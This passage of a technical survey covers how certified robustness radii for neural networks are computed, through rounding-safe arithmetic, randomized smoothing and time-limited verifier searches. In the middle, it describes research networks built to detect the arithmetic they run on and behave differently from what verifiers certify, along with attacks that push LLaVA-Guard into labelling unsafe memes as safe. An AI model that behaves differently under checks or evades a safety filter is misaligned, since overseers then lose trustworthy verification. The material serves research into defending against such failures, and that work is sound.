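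A grid can miss a passing interval that lies between two of its points. The upper passing interval in the counterexample is 0.231 wide, so any grid with a spacing of 0.23 or less finds it. For a trained network, nobody knows the width in advance, so a scan reduces the chance of missing a passing radius but does not rule it out.

### The monotone envelope

The monotone envelope of a certificate is the highest value that J takes at the current radius or any larger one:

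E(ε) = maximum of J(r) over all r ≥ ε

The envelope at ε is the highest value of J(r) over all radii r ≥ ε, or the least upper bound if J has jumps and no single highest value. The envelope never rises with ε, because a larger ε leaves fewer radii to choose from. It is also a valid certificate. For any r ≥ ε, J(r) is at most the true worst margin at r, which is at most the true worst margin at ε. Each J(r) is therefore a valid lower bound at ε, and so is the envelope.

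In the counterexample, the envelope equals J up to ε = 1, stays at 0.02 from 1 to 2, and then follows J down to zero at 2.054. Up to ε = 2 it equals the true worst margin, even though the parallel lines alone fail over much of that range.

Bisection on the envelope would always find the largest certified radius, but computing the envelope exactly requires J at every larger radius. A program can instead take the maximum of J over the radii it has tested, which is still a valid lower bound and requires only storing earlier results. A search should return the largest radius that has passed, even if smaller ones failed.

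### Certificates that rounding breaks

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but near the largest certified radius even a tiny rounding error can turn a failure into a pass.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for adversarial examples inside ℓ2 radii that software had certified. Their attack finds the direction in which the decision boundary appears closest and moves the input almost exactly the certified distance in that direction. It then tries many neighbouring floating-point values to find one that rounding pushes across the boundary. Any success shows that the certificate is unsound in practice.

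For linear classifiers, the certified radius comes from the exact formula in the first section. On random classifiers with up to 100 inputs, Jin and colleagues found that the success rate levelled off at around 50% when they measured the perturbation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can slightly underestimate its size. The rate was about 5% when they used a guaranteed upper bound on the size instead. On linear classifiers trained to separate pairs of MNIST digits, the highest rates were 23.24% with the floating-point measurement and 0.16% with the upper bound. Much of the higher success rate therefore comes from error in measuring the perturbation, but some certificates were wrong even under the stricter test.

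For neural networks, Jin and colleagues used only the ordinary measurement. They moved each image in small steps until the prediction changed, then asked a verifier to certify the distance travelled:

| Verifier and network | Adversarial images found | Wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, one hidden unit | 2,078 | 53 (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer solver, 100 hidden units | 9,671 | 1,531 (15.8%) |
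| Mixed-integer solver, 100 hidden units with positive weights | 8,406 | 5,108 (60.8%) |

The mixed-integer solver's higher rates probably come partly from its tolerances, since such solvers accept small violations of their constraints. The steps were only 0.00001 long, so these results show errors very close to the boundary and do not suggest that the certified radii were far too large.

Subtracting a small constant from the radius would have prevented many of these failures, but it doesn't prove that the reduced radius is correct, because the rounding error depends on the size of the numbers and how many operations the program performs. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with input values of 3.3 billion and weights of 3.3 billionths, for which the error in the radius grew to about 1,000 as the number of inputs increased. Pixel values between 0 and 1 give much smaller errors,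 but a guarantee still requires a bound on them.

### Rounding in the safe direction

Rounded interval arithmetic provides that bound. It replaces each number with an interval and, after every operation, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. The exact result lies inside the interval, so the lower end is safe to report. Jin and colleagues proved that a certificate computed this way is sound if every operation in it has a rounded interval version. When they tested the repair on random linear classifiers, it reduced the attack's success rate to 0% under both ways of measuring the perturbation.

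Only the final check of J in a search over radii needs outward rounding. The program recomputes the limits and J at the candidate radius, rounding outwards at every operation, including those that define the edges of the ball. It accepts the radius if the lower end of the interval for J is at least zero.

Rounding the reported radius down matters even in the worked example. The largest passing radius is about 2.0538. Ordinary rounding gives 2.054, where J is −0.00007 and the certificate fails, so the certified radius to three decimals is 2.053.

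The same check can produce a valid bound from an approximate solution of the linear program. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the verifier can insert the solver's slopes into J and evaluate it with outward rounding. The bound then holds even if the solver's own answer is inaccurate. Many research tools skip this step. Yang and colleagues, for instance, ignored floating-point error because sound linear programming was too slow for their experiments.

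Comparing verifiers is a weaker safeguard. According to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), the annual verification competition has used majority voting when tools disagree because of numerical tolerances, but several tools can make the same rounding error. The paper instead builds test networks whose robustness is mathematically proven, so a verifier's answer can be checked without relying on another verifier.

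Outward rounding guarantees a statement about the network as a function on real numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that the deployed network also rounds, so its output can depend on the order of operations. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next.

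Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their predictions to suit. Every verifier they tested certified behaviour that the deployed network did not have. They made these networks malicious on purpose, and an ordinary network would normally deviate much less from its certified behaviour. But the largest certified radius leaves almost no margin for even a small deviation, so a guarantee for the deployed network must also cover the arithmetic of the machine that runs it. Szász and colleagues argue that such a guarantee is much harder to compute, and mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known bound, as one possible approach.

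## Radii for classifiers smoothed with random noise, 2019 to 2026

The certificates so far come from tracing a ball of inputs through the layers of a network, and the fast ones get looser as networks get deeper. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from the original network without analyzing its layers. The new classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that with Gaussian noise, a short formula gives the new classifier's certified ℓ2 radius without a search. Many other kinds of noise and perturbation have no such formula, so their radii must be found by search.

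### The Gaussian formula

The original network is the base classifier, and the new one is the smoothed classifier. Smoothing adds an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation σ to every number in the input x. Let p be the probability that the base classifier puts a noisy copy of x in class c. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier predicts c.

Moving the input a distance r also moves the centre of the noise, which changes the probability of c. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier except p, so it has to cover the worst classifier with that value. This classifier assigns c to the points that are least likely under the moved noise relative to the original noise. For Gaussian noise, those points fill one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. The guaranteed probability follows in three steps:

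1. Measure positions along the direction of the perturbation, with x at 0. The noise in that direction is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.
2. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most z. For class c to have probability p, the boundary must lie at σΦ⁻¹(p).
3. After the perturbation the noise is centred on r, so the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r away. The probability of c is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

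This probability falls strictly as r grows, so the certificate is monotone. It equals one half when Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ is zero, which gives the radius

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. The guaranteed probability is 0.75 at a distance of 0.3 and 0.24 at a distance of 1.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot justify a larger radius, because the flat-boundary classifier's prediction changes just beyond that radius. For a linear base classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. The linear example in the first section had an ℓ2 radius of 0.63. Smoothing it with σ = 0.5 gives p = 0.897, from which the formula again gives 0.63.

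A second version also uses the probability q of the runner-up class: r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify a radius even when p is below one half. For example, with σ = 0.5, p = 0.45 and q = 0.2, the radius is 0.18.

### The radius belongs to the smoothed classifier

Suppose a base classifier with one input number predicts A everywhere except between 0.01 and 0.02, where it predicts B. Its exact radius at x = 0 is 0.01. With σ = 0.5, only about 0.8% of noisy copies land in the B interval, so p is 0.992 and the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 1.2. The base classifier still has its adversarial example at 0.01, so the radius of 1.2 guarantees nothing if it is deployed without the noise.

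Smoothing can also change the prediction at the original input. The one-input classifier from the earlier sections predicts A for inputs between −2 and 1.5. With σ = 3, only 44% of noisy copies of the input 0 fall in that range, so the smoothed classifier predicts B at 0.

Larger noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues used noise with standard deviation σ = 0.25 and certified 49% of test images as correctly classified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67%. With σ = 1, they certified 12% at a radius of 3, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. At the time, no other certification method worked on full-size ImageNet images.

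These ℓ2 radii guarantee only small ℓ∞ radii, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can have an ℓ2 size of up to ε times the square root of the number of input values. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0013, about a third of one grey level.

### Estimating p from samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first had the network classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that class appeared. From this count, a standard confidence bound gives a number that is below the true p with probability at least 99.9%. The program puts this lower bound into the formula, or abstains if the bound is not above one half. Certifying one ImageNet image this way took 110 seconds.

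If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.897 and the radius drops from 0.641 to 0.632. If 900 of 1,000 agree, the radius drops to about 0.56.

The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n), where α is the allowed probability of error. For α = 0.001 the caps are:

| Noisy copies | Largest radius the program can report | With σ = 0.5 |
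|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula requires about 218,000. A base classifier that always returns the same class has an infinite exact radius, but the number of samples still limits the radius that can be certified.

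Unlike a correctly computed deterministic radius, this radius can be too large if the random sample is unusually favourable. The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately, so among 10,000 certified images, up to ten on average could have a radius that is too large.

The deployed classifier also has to sample noisy copies of the input, and it abstains when the vote is too close. With 100 copies per prediction, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures, and with 10,000 it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie and force many abstentions, but can't change the class that would win with unlimited samples.

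### When the formula has no inverse

Some other noise distributions still give a formula for the radius. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) showed that uniform noise between −γ and γ certifies an ℓ1 radius of γ(2p − 1).

Even with Gaussian noise, finding the radius can require a numerical search. In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) asked how far an input can move before a label drops out of the k most probable ones. A label drops out only if k other labels overtake it, so the certificate compares the label's guaranteed probability with the average that a group of other labels could reach. This comparison can't be solved algebraically for the radius. But the difference between the two sides falls as the radius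 grows, so Jia and colleagues use bisection until the bracket is narrower than 0.00001 and return a radius at which the difference is still non-negative. For k = 5, they certified 62.8% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5.

This search takes almost no computation because the sampling happens once, before the search starts, and each test only evaluates Φ a few times. In the earlier sections, every test required another verifier run.

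### Counting changed pixels

The ℓ0 distance counts how many input values differ, regardless of how much each one differs. Lee and colleagues certify radii in this distance using noise that keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen at random.

Suppose that noise flips each pixel of a black-and-white image with probability 0.2, and that an attacker changes one pixel before the noise is added. The noisy pixel then shows its original value with probability 0.2, compared with 0.8 without the attack. The worst base classifier assigns class c to this outcome first, which uses up 0.8 of p and leaves only 0.2 after the attack. The remaining p − 0.8 goes to the other outcome, which the attack makes four times as likely. The guaranteed probability of class c is therefore 0.2 + 4(p − 0.8), which exceeds one half when p is above 0.875.

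The same calculation gives a threshold for each number of changes:

| Changed pixels | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8750 |
| 2 | 0.9688 |
| 3 | 0.9922 |

The thresholds cannot fall as the number of changed pixels grows, because a worst-case classifier can ignore an additional changed pixel. The certified radius is therefore the largest number of changed pixels whose threshold is below p. For an image with p = 0.97, the radius is two pixels.

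Computing the thresholds took longer, about four days each, but Lee and colleagues needed to do it only once for all images and models. The probabilities for a whole ImageNet picture are too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so they used exact large integers, with binary search for the divisions. They rounded each threshold up, which can only make the certificate stricter. Much of this computation looks avoidable, because unchanged pixels have the same noise before and after the attack. They therefore cancel out of the comparison, and the thresholds do not depend on the image size.

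On MNIST digits reduced to black and white, the method certified 92.1% of test images against one changed pixel and 77.4% against two. Lee and colleagues also tried every possible change of one or two pixels and found that 95.4% and 92.6% of the images were actually robust. The certificate is nearly exact for one pixel but misses many robust images for two, because it has to hold for every base classifier with the same p.

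### Bisection inside bisection

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies inputs with a discrete part and a continuous part, such as a text prompt with an image. The attacker may change up to d tokens (the units of text the model reads) and move the image by an ℓ2 distance r. The smoothed classifier randomly replaces tokens and adds Gaussian noise to the image.

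The worst base classifier again assigns class c to the outcomes whose likelihood rises least under the attack. Here it needs a cut-off t on the combined likelihood ratio of text and image. For each possible noisy text z, let P(z) be its probability before the attack, Q(z) its probability after it, and γ(z) = Q(z)/P(z). The outcomes below the cut-off have total probability

F(t) = Σ P(z) · Φ( r/(2σ) + (σ/r) · log(t/γ(z)) )

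before the attack, and

V(t, r) = Σ Q(z) · Φ( −r/(2σ) + (σ/r) · log(t/γ(z)) )

after it. The algorithm has two loops:

1. The outer bisection picks a radius r.
2. For that r, the inner bisection finds the cut-off t at which F(t) = p.
3. The outer bisection evaluates V at this cut-off. The radius r passes if V is above the decision threshold τ, usually one half.

The inner loop works because F rises strictly from 0 to 1 as t grows, so exactly one cut-off fits. With text alone, F would rise in steps and could jump past p, but the Gaussian noise on the image smooths it. The outer loop works only if V does not rise as r grows. Delattre and colleagues prove this from the spread of the likelihood ratio. The ratio's average before the attack is always 1, and a larger r spreads its values more widely around that average. V is the share of the average that comes from the lowest values, and that share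 shrinks as the spread grows.

For a small example, let the discrete part be a single yes-or-no field that the noise flips with probability 0.25, and take σ = 0.5, p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5. The attacker changes the field and moves the continuous part by r. Starting from a bracket of 0 to 1, the outer search runs as follows:

| r | Cut-off t | V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.27 | 0.576 | pass |
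| 0.75 | 3.95 | 0.418 | fail |
| 0.625 | 4.16 | 0.498 | fail |
| 0.5625 | 4.23 | 0.538 | pass |

The search converges to a radius of 0.622. If the field stays fixed, the Gaussian formula gives a radius of 0.822, and if only the field changes, the guaranteed probability is 0.85. These two separate certificates cannot replace a joint one, because an attack that changes the field and moves the rest by 0.75 is within both separate guarantees, but the joint certificate does not cover it.

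Both loops return the lower end of their bracket. A cut-off slightly below the true one makes V slightly too small, so the test may reject a radius that should pass but never accepts one that should fail. The outer loop returns a radius that passed this stricter test, so the guarantee holds. Delattre and colleagues add that this radius is within the outer tolerance of the best one, but that is true only if the inner error is negligible, since wrongly rejecting a radius can lower the result.

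### Experiments with text and images

The main test used LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels combinations of text and images as safe or unsafe. Delattre and colleagues collected 400 memes that the model judged unsafe even though it judged the text and the image safe separately. The attacker tries to get an unsafe meme labelled safe by adding tokens to the end of the text and altering the image. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies and 99% confidence. On the 100 memes for which at least one method certified something, the averages were:

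| Method | Image radius (ℓ2) | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Noise on the text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Noise on both | 3.76, with one added token | 3.07 |

Covering both kinds of attack reduces the certified radius only slightly here. The reduction is larger when the attacker may replace any token in the prompt, with the average radius falling from 1.02 tokens to 0.33. The joint certificate took about 500 seconds per meme, compared with 156 for images alone. Running the model took nearly all of that time, and the certificate calculations, including the root-finding, added less than a second.

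These image radii are not comparable with Cohen and colleagues', because the threshold τ is 0.000046 instead of one half. The smoothed classifier labels a meme unsafe if the model classifies more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies as unsafe. For images alone, the radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), and the second term contributes 3.91σ. The radius of 3.99 is consistent with σ = 1, the larger of the two noise levels tested, and p of about 0.53. With a threshold of one half, the same p would give a radius of 0.08. A low threshold makes sense for a filter that must not miss unsafe content, but a harmless meme will also trigger the filter if the model classifies a tiny fraction of its noisy copies as unsafe.

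A simpler test used a linear classifier on census records. With no categorical fields changed, the method certified over 30% of records at a radius of 1.9 in the numerical fields, but with two changed, it certified none beyond 0.75.

### Using more than one probability

The Gaussian radius is the largest that can be certified from p alone, so a larger one requires more information about the base classifier, and usually has no simple formula. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also estimate the probability of the class under a second noise distribution, and compute the radius by numerical optimisation. They prove that if the base classifier makes almost no errors under small noise, a suitable choice of noise gives an ℓ2 radius that grows with the square root of the input dimension. This growth would offset the shrinking of the ℓ∞ radius on large images.

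Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, find the same trade-off for models that predict a number. Their certified radius is the largest at which the smoothed output moves by no more than a chosen tolerance. A bound on the variance of the base model's output under noise gives a formula for this radius. Also using the slope of the smoothed output gives a tighter bound, but they then have to find the radius by bisection. With σ = 0.5, a variance of 0.04, a slope of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.2, using the slope raises the radius from 0.42 to 0.48.

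*Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) searches over nearby inputs instead. If a point at distance s from x has a certified radius R and the same predicted class, x has a radius of at least R − s. Following the gradient towards better points enlarged the radius for more than 80% of images in Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, by about 5% on average. Unlike bisection, which reuses one estimate of p, this search draws new samples at every point. Keeping the largest of many sampled radii favours radii that are too large by chance, so 99.9% confidence in the final radius requires a stricter confidence level at each point, or fresh samples at the chosen point.

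## Searching with complete verifiers under time limits, 2023 to 2026

In randomized smoothing, testing another radius after sampling takes almost no computation. A complete verifier has to run again for each radius, and one run can take hours. Researchers therefore set a time limit, and some runs end without an answer. Between 2023 and 2026, several groups changed the search to handle missing answers or to reuse work from one radius when testing the next.

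### Why the last queries take longest

Branch and bound splits a query into cases, such as a ReLU being on or off, until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. The number of cases depends on how close the queried radius is to the exact radius. The worst margin is large well below the exact radius, so a loose bound is enough. Just below the exact radius, the worst margin is barely positive, so the bound's error must be smaller still. Suppose the first bound is too low by 0.5, and each round of splitting doubles the number of cases and halves the error. A worst margin of 0.1 then takes three rounds and 8 cases, while a worst margin of 0.001 takes nine rounds and 512 cases. Counterexamples exist just above the exact radius, but they are hard to find because they fill only a tiny part of the ball.

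With every query, bisection moves towards the radii where proofs give way to counterexamples. The baseline runs in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* concentrated on such radii for three small MNIST networks. Of 798 queries with a one-hour limit, 474 timed out, 285 ended in a proof and only 36 in a counterexample. The solver was general-purpose and doesn't run attacks, which probably explains why it found so few counterexamples.

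### What a time-out does to the bracket

A proof raises the lower end of the bracket and a counterexample lowers the upper end, but a time-out is no reason to move either. If a search counts a time-out as a failure and lowers the upper end, the certified radius it returns is still valid. However, the upper end is no longer an attack radius, and the exact radius may lie above it.

Bosman and colleagues define the verification gap as the distance between the largest radius with a proof and the smallest radius with a counterexample. Suppose a search tests radii 0.002 apart and finds a proof at 0.041 and a counterexample at 0.049, but the queries at 0.043, 0.045 and 0.047 time out. The certified radius is 0.041 and the gap is 0.008, four times the spacing.

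A time-out does not always widen the gap. If the query at 0.045 times out but the one at 0.047 ends in a proof, that proof also covers 0.045. A search should therefore try radii on both sides of a time-out before stopping. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for this. After a time-out at the midpoint, the search tests the radius a quarter of the way up the bracket, then three quarters, one eighth and seven eighths. For a bracket from 0.04 to 0.08, the order is 0.06, 0.05, 0.07, 0.045 and 0.075. Once a query returns an answer, the search updates the bracket and goes back to its midpoint. Queries near the ends are more likely to finish, but each answer there removes less of the bracket.

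### Testing several radii in parallel

Ordinary bisection can't choose its next radius until the current query ends, so one hard query can hold up the search for the full time limit. In a 2025 journal article that extends a 2023 workshop paper, Bosman and colleagues instead run k queries at once. They adapted k-binary search, a method that Cicalese and colleagues had analysed for searches in which answers arrive late and at most one never arrives. It works as follows:

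1. Divide the bracket into k + 1 equal parts and start a query at each of the k dividing points.
2. After a proof, raise the lower end to that radius and cancel any queries at smaller radii.
3. After a counterexample, lower the upper end to that radius and cancel any queries at larger radii.
4. Keep any query that is still inside the bracket, and start new ones until k are running again.

With k = 2, a bracket from 0 to 0.09 and an exact radius of 0.04, the first two queries test 0.03 and 0.06. If the query at 0.03 finishes first with a proof, the bracket becomes 0.03 to 0.09 and the query at 0.06 continues. The program then starts a query at 0.045. If that query finds a counterexample, the program cancels the one at 0.06, because the larger ball contains the same counterexample. The search has then narrowed the bracket to between 0.03 and 0.045 without waiting for the query at 0.06 to finish.

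Bosman and colleagues say that a new query goes at the midpoint of the new range. In this example, the midpoint of 0.03 to 0.09 is 0.06, where a query is already running, so a program needs another rule. The example uses the point halfway between the lower end and the running query.

Their main experiment used 12 MNIST networks with ordinary training and the first 100 images of both the training set and the test set, leaving out misclassified images. The search chose from 200 ℓ∞ radii between 0.001 and 0.399. Each query ran a branch-and-bound verifier on one processor core for up to an hour. On the training images, they compared five values of k:

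| Queries at once (k) | Average queries | Most queries | Wall-clock time | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 74 | 9,781 s | 10,162 s |
| 2 | 11.8 | 19 | 6,717 s | 12,750 s |
| 4 | 18.3 | 31 | 5,574 s | 19,582 s |
| 8 | 28.5 | 54 | 4,433 s | 27,234 s |
| 16 | 22.5 | 54 | 5,878 s | 15,657 s |

Wall-clock time is how long the user waits, and processor time is the total time used by all the cores. Going from one query to two cut average wall-clock time by 31% and raised processor time by 25%. Going from two to eight cut wall-clock time by a further 34% but more than doubled processor time. All five settings found the same radii.

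With 200 radii, bisection needs at most eight queries if every query returns an answer. Missing answers raised the average to 12.7 for k = 1. Across all five settings, 9% of queries, or 1.68 per search, ended without an answer. Almost two thirds of these ran out of memory and the rest ran out of time. Memory limits the gain from parallel queries, because a larger k leaves less memory for each query. Bosman and colleagues attribute the longer wait at k = 16 to this. It may also explain the lower processor time there, since a query that runs out of memory stops early.

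Parallel queries help most when a user wants the radius of one input quickly. For a large set of images, the same cores could instead work on different images, each with k = 1. That setting used the least processor time per image, so it would probably finish the whole set sooner.

With k = 2, missing answers widened the verification gap in only 61 of 2,301 searches (2.6%) across training and test images, but these networks were small. The share was much higher for networks with adversarial training, and many of the bounds on colour photographs and traffic signs were too loose to be dependable. The larger networks also needed α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors. Bosman and colleagues could not practically cancel a running query on that hardware, so they went back to running one query at a time.

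### Carrying conflicts to smaller radii

Elsaleh and colleagues avoid some of the work that bisection repeats from one radius to the next. When branch and bound rules out a combination of ReLU states, such as "unit 3 on and unit 7 off", their program records it as a conflict, meaning that no input in the ball both produces those states and changes the prediction. The conflict also holds at every smaller radius, because a smaller ball contains only inputs from the larger one. It may not hold at a larger radius, because one of the added inputs could be a counterexample with those states.

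The one-input classifier from the first section shows both directions. Its margin is 2 + x when the ReLU is off and 9 − 6x when it is on, and the exact radius around the input 0 is 1.5.

- At radius 1.8, the margin is at least 0.2 with the ReLU off, so "off" is a conflict. With the ReLU on, the verifier finds a counterexample.
- At radius 1.2, the conflict "off" still holds, so the verifier checks only the other case. The margin there is at least 1.8, which completes the proof and makes "on" a conflict at this radius.
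- At radius 1.6, the verifier may reuse "off" from radius 1.8 but not "on" from radius 1.2. If it used both, no cases would remain and it would report a proof, although the margin at x = 1.6 is −0.6.

A longer search shows which queries can reuse conflicts. Suppose the bracket runs from 0 to 0.16, the exact radius is 0.052, and every counterexample lies at the full distance tested.

| Query | Radius | Result | Reuses conflicts from |
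|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | counterexample | none |
| 2 | 0.04 | proof | query 1 |
| 3 | 0.06 | counterexample | query 1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | proof | queries 1 and 3 |
| 5 | 0.055 | counterexample | queries 1 and 3 |
| 6 | 0.0525 | counterexample | queries 1, 3 and 5 |

No later query can use the conflicts from queries 2 and 4. After a proof, bisection tests only larger radii, where the conflicts from that proof may not hold. This limits the method, because a proof has to rule out every combination and so produces the most complete set of conflicts. The reusable conflicts come from queries that found a counterexample, which may have stopped early, and from queries that timed out. Even a query that timed out can therefore speed up later queries at smaller radii.

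Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou. A SAT solver, which handles constraints on true-or-false variables, stores the conflicts and compares them with each new case. The verifier skips any case that contains a stored conflict. If a case matches a conflict in all but one unit, the verifier sets that unit to the opposite state without a split.

The search for the radius covered 1,000 MNIST test images on one fully connected network, to a precision of 0.001. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images solved from 160 to 185. Each search recorded 107 conflicts on average, but inherited conflicts let the verifier skip a case or fix a unit only about eight times. More than 80% of the images remained unsolved, so the time limit was a much bigger obstacle than the repeated work the method removed.

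The same method gave a larger gain on queries about a spacecraft controller, where conflicts can always be reused. When a query timed out, the program split its input region in half and tried each half separately. Each half lies inside the original region, so every conflict found for that region still applies. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

### Warm-starting the solver

Warm-starting starts a solver from the search tree of an earlier problem. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* tests this with SYMPHONY, an open-source mixed-integer solver that can save and reload its tree.

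In a mixed-integer program for a fixed radius ε, the radius appears only in the limits on the input pixels. If only these limits change, the dual solution that the solver found for each case still satisfies the dual constraints, so it gives a valid bound at the new radius without the solver having to solve another linear program. Unlike a conflict, this bound can be reused at both smaller and larger radii. At a larger radius, it may be too weak to rule out a case, which the solver then has to reopen.

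The study took pairs of radii for which verification ended in a proof, and started the run at the larger radius from the search tree of the smaller one. The average time fell by 89% to 97%, depending on the network. On the smallest network, it fell from 538 to 16 seconds. These averages cover 1,780 pairs drawn from only 285 proofs, so a single image can count many times.

When both queries in a pair end in a counterexample, the average time rose from 142 to 731 seconds, and 116 of 120 queries became slower. The old tree records where the solver has already searched, which helps with a proof but may delay finding a counterexample that a fresh search would find quickly.

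Starting from the nearest solved radius also settled 191 queries that had timed out in the baseline runs. The study tried trees from other images and other networks too. Its conclusion reports 300 newly solved queries out of 474, although the results by category add up to 255.

These gains may not carry over to the fastest verifiers. SYMPHONY is not a leading solver for this task, so its baseline times leave more room for improvement. The method also works best when the limits ℓ and u on each ReLU stay the same. These limits are coefficients of the on-off variables in the mixed-integer program, so recomputing them for a new ball changes the constraints and makes less of the old tree reusable. But keeping the old limits can also slow the solver, since Tjeng and colleagues' solver was much slower with limits that ignored the ball. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger in a search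 over radii.

### Radii for transformers

Transformers are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Exact methods exist but don't scale to large models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) therefore uses an incomplete verifier, BuFFeT, to search for radii. The search starts at a radius of 0.01, doubles it until the check fails, then bisects a fixed number of times. It returns the lower end of the bracket, so any positive radius it reports has passed the check.

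BuFFeT improves the bound on each product. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and also at most k. The smaller of the two is the tightest choice, but it is not a linear function, and the verifier needs linear bounds. An earlier verifier, CrownBaF, always used the same one of the two. Liu and colleagues use the mixture

qk ≤ (1 − α)q + αk

which is valid for every α between 0 and 1. They derive it by writing the smaller of two numbers a and b as a − max(0, a − b) and replacing the ReLU with a line of slope α, as in earlier sections. One version of BuFFeT sets α to 0 or 1 by the same rule as CROWN, and another optimises it.

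The experiments covered ten models that classify the sentiment of reviews, with 140 tasks per model. The perturbation changed the vector representing a single word and was measured in ℓ1. On models with six layers, the optimised version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as CrownBaF's, and the rule-based version up to 1.8 times as large. On one-layer models the differences were small. The optimised version was much slower. On one dataset, its search on the six-layer model took 974 seconds on average, compared with 13 for the rule-based version and 11 for CrownBaF.

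Optimisation also makes the result of a check depend on how long it runs. In one example, the lower bound on the margin became positive only after about 800 steps, so the check would have failed with a limit of 500 steps. Bisection would then have discarded that radius and every larger one, as it does when it counts a time-out as a failure.

Even a correct radius has limited meaning for text, because the ball around a word's vector may contain few vectors that correspond to real words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining their verifier with methods that choose regions around meaningful substitutes.

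### Test cases with a known exact radius

When a query times out near the end of a search, the user can't tell whether the network is robust at that radius. VeriStress-GT, the test framework from *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, includes cases where the answer is known. It makes them by computing the exact ℓ∞ radius with a mixed-integer program and setting the test radius slightly below it. The network is then robust by a very small margin, and bisection reaches queries like this last.

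The study ran five leading verifiers on 31 such cases, with a limit of ten minutes each. NeuralSAT answered 27 correctly and nnenum 24, while α,β-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT each answered 19. The order was different on other kinds of test. PyRAT solved all 14 cases, and nnenum none, on a set of networks in which pairs of ReLUs can never both be off. The best verifier for the last queries of a search may therefore not be the best overall.

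At 0.999 times the exact radius, several verifiers wrongly reported that the network was not robust, mostly because of their numerical tolerances. In a search, such an answer would set the upper end of the bracket just below the exact radius, so the certified radius would be slightly smaller than it could be. Running the network on the reported counterexample can often catch the error.

A false proof is more serious because it produces a certified radius that is too large. The study also found this error when it tested radii above the exact one. A widely used verifier mishandled conditions of the form "at least one rival wins", which a search against all rival classes has to check. The developers have since fixed the bug.

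The known answers in these cases depend on a mixed-integer solver's tolerances too, so the computed exact radius may be slightly wrong. If it is 0.05, a test at 0.999 times that value is only 0.00005 below it. If the computed radius is too large by more than that, a counterexample that the test treats as false could be real. Most of the framework's other cases avoid this problem because their robustness follows from a formula, but those formulas do not give the exact radius.

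## Comparing models by their radii

Each search described so far returns a radius for one input. To compare two classifiers, researchers compute radii for many inputs and summarise them, and which classifier ranks higher can depend on the summary they choose. The radii also depend on the verifier and the random seed used in training. A difference between two summaries may therefore be weak evidence of which classifier is more robust.

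### Means, medians and curves

The simplest summaries are the mean and the median radius. Sorting the radii gives a curve that shows, for any ε, the share of inputs with a radius of at least ε. If misclassified inputs are given a radius of zero, this share is the certified accuracy at ε, which is the fraction of inputs that the model provably classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε.

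Suppose that two models have these radii on the same five inputs, and that model B misclassifies the first one:

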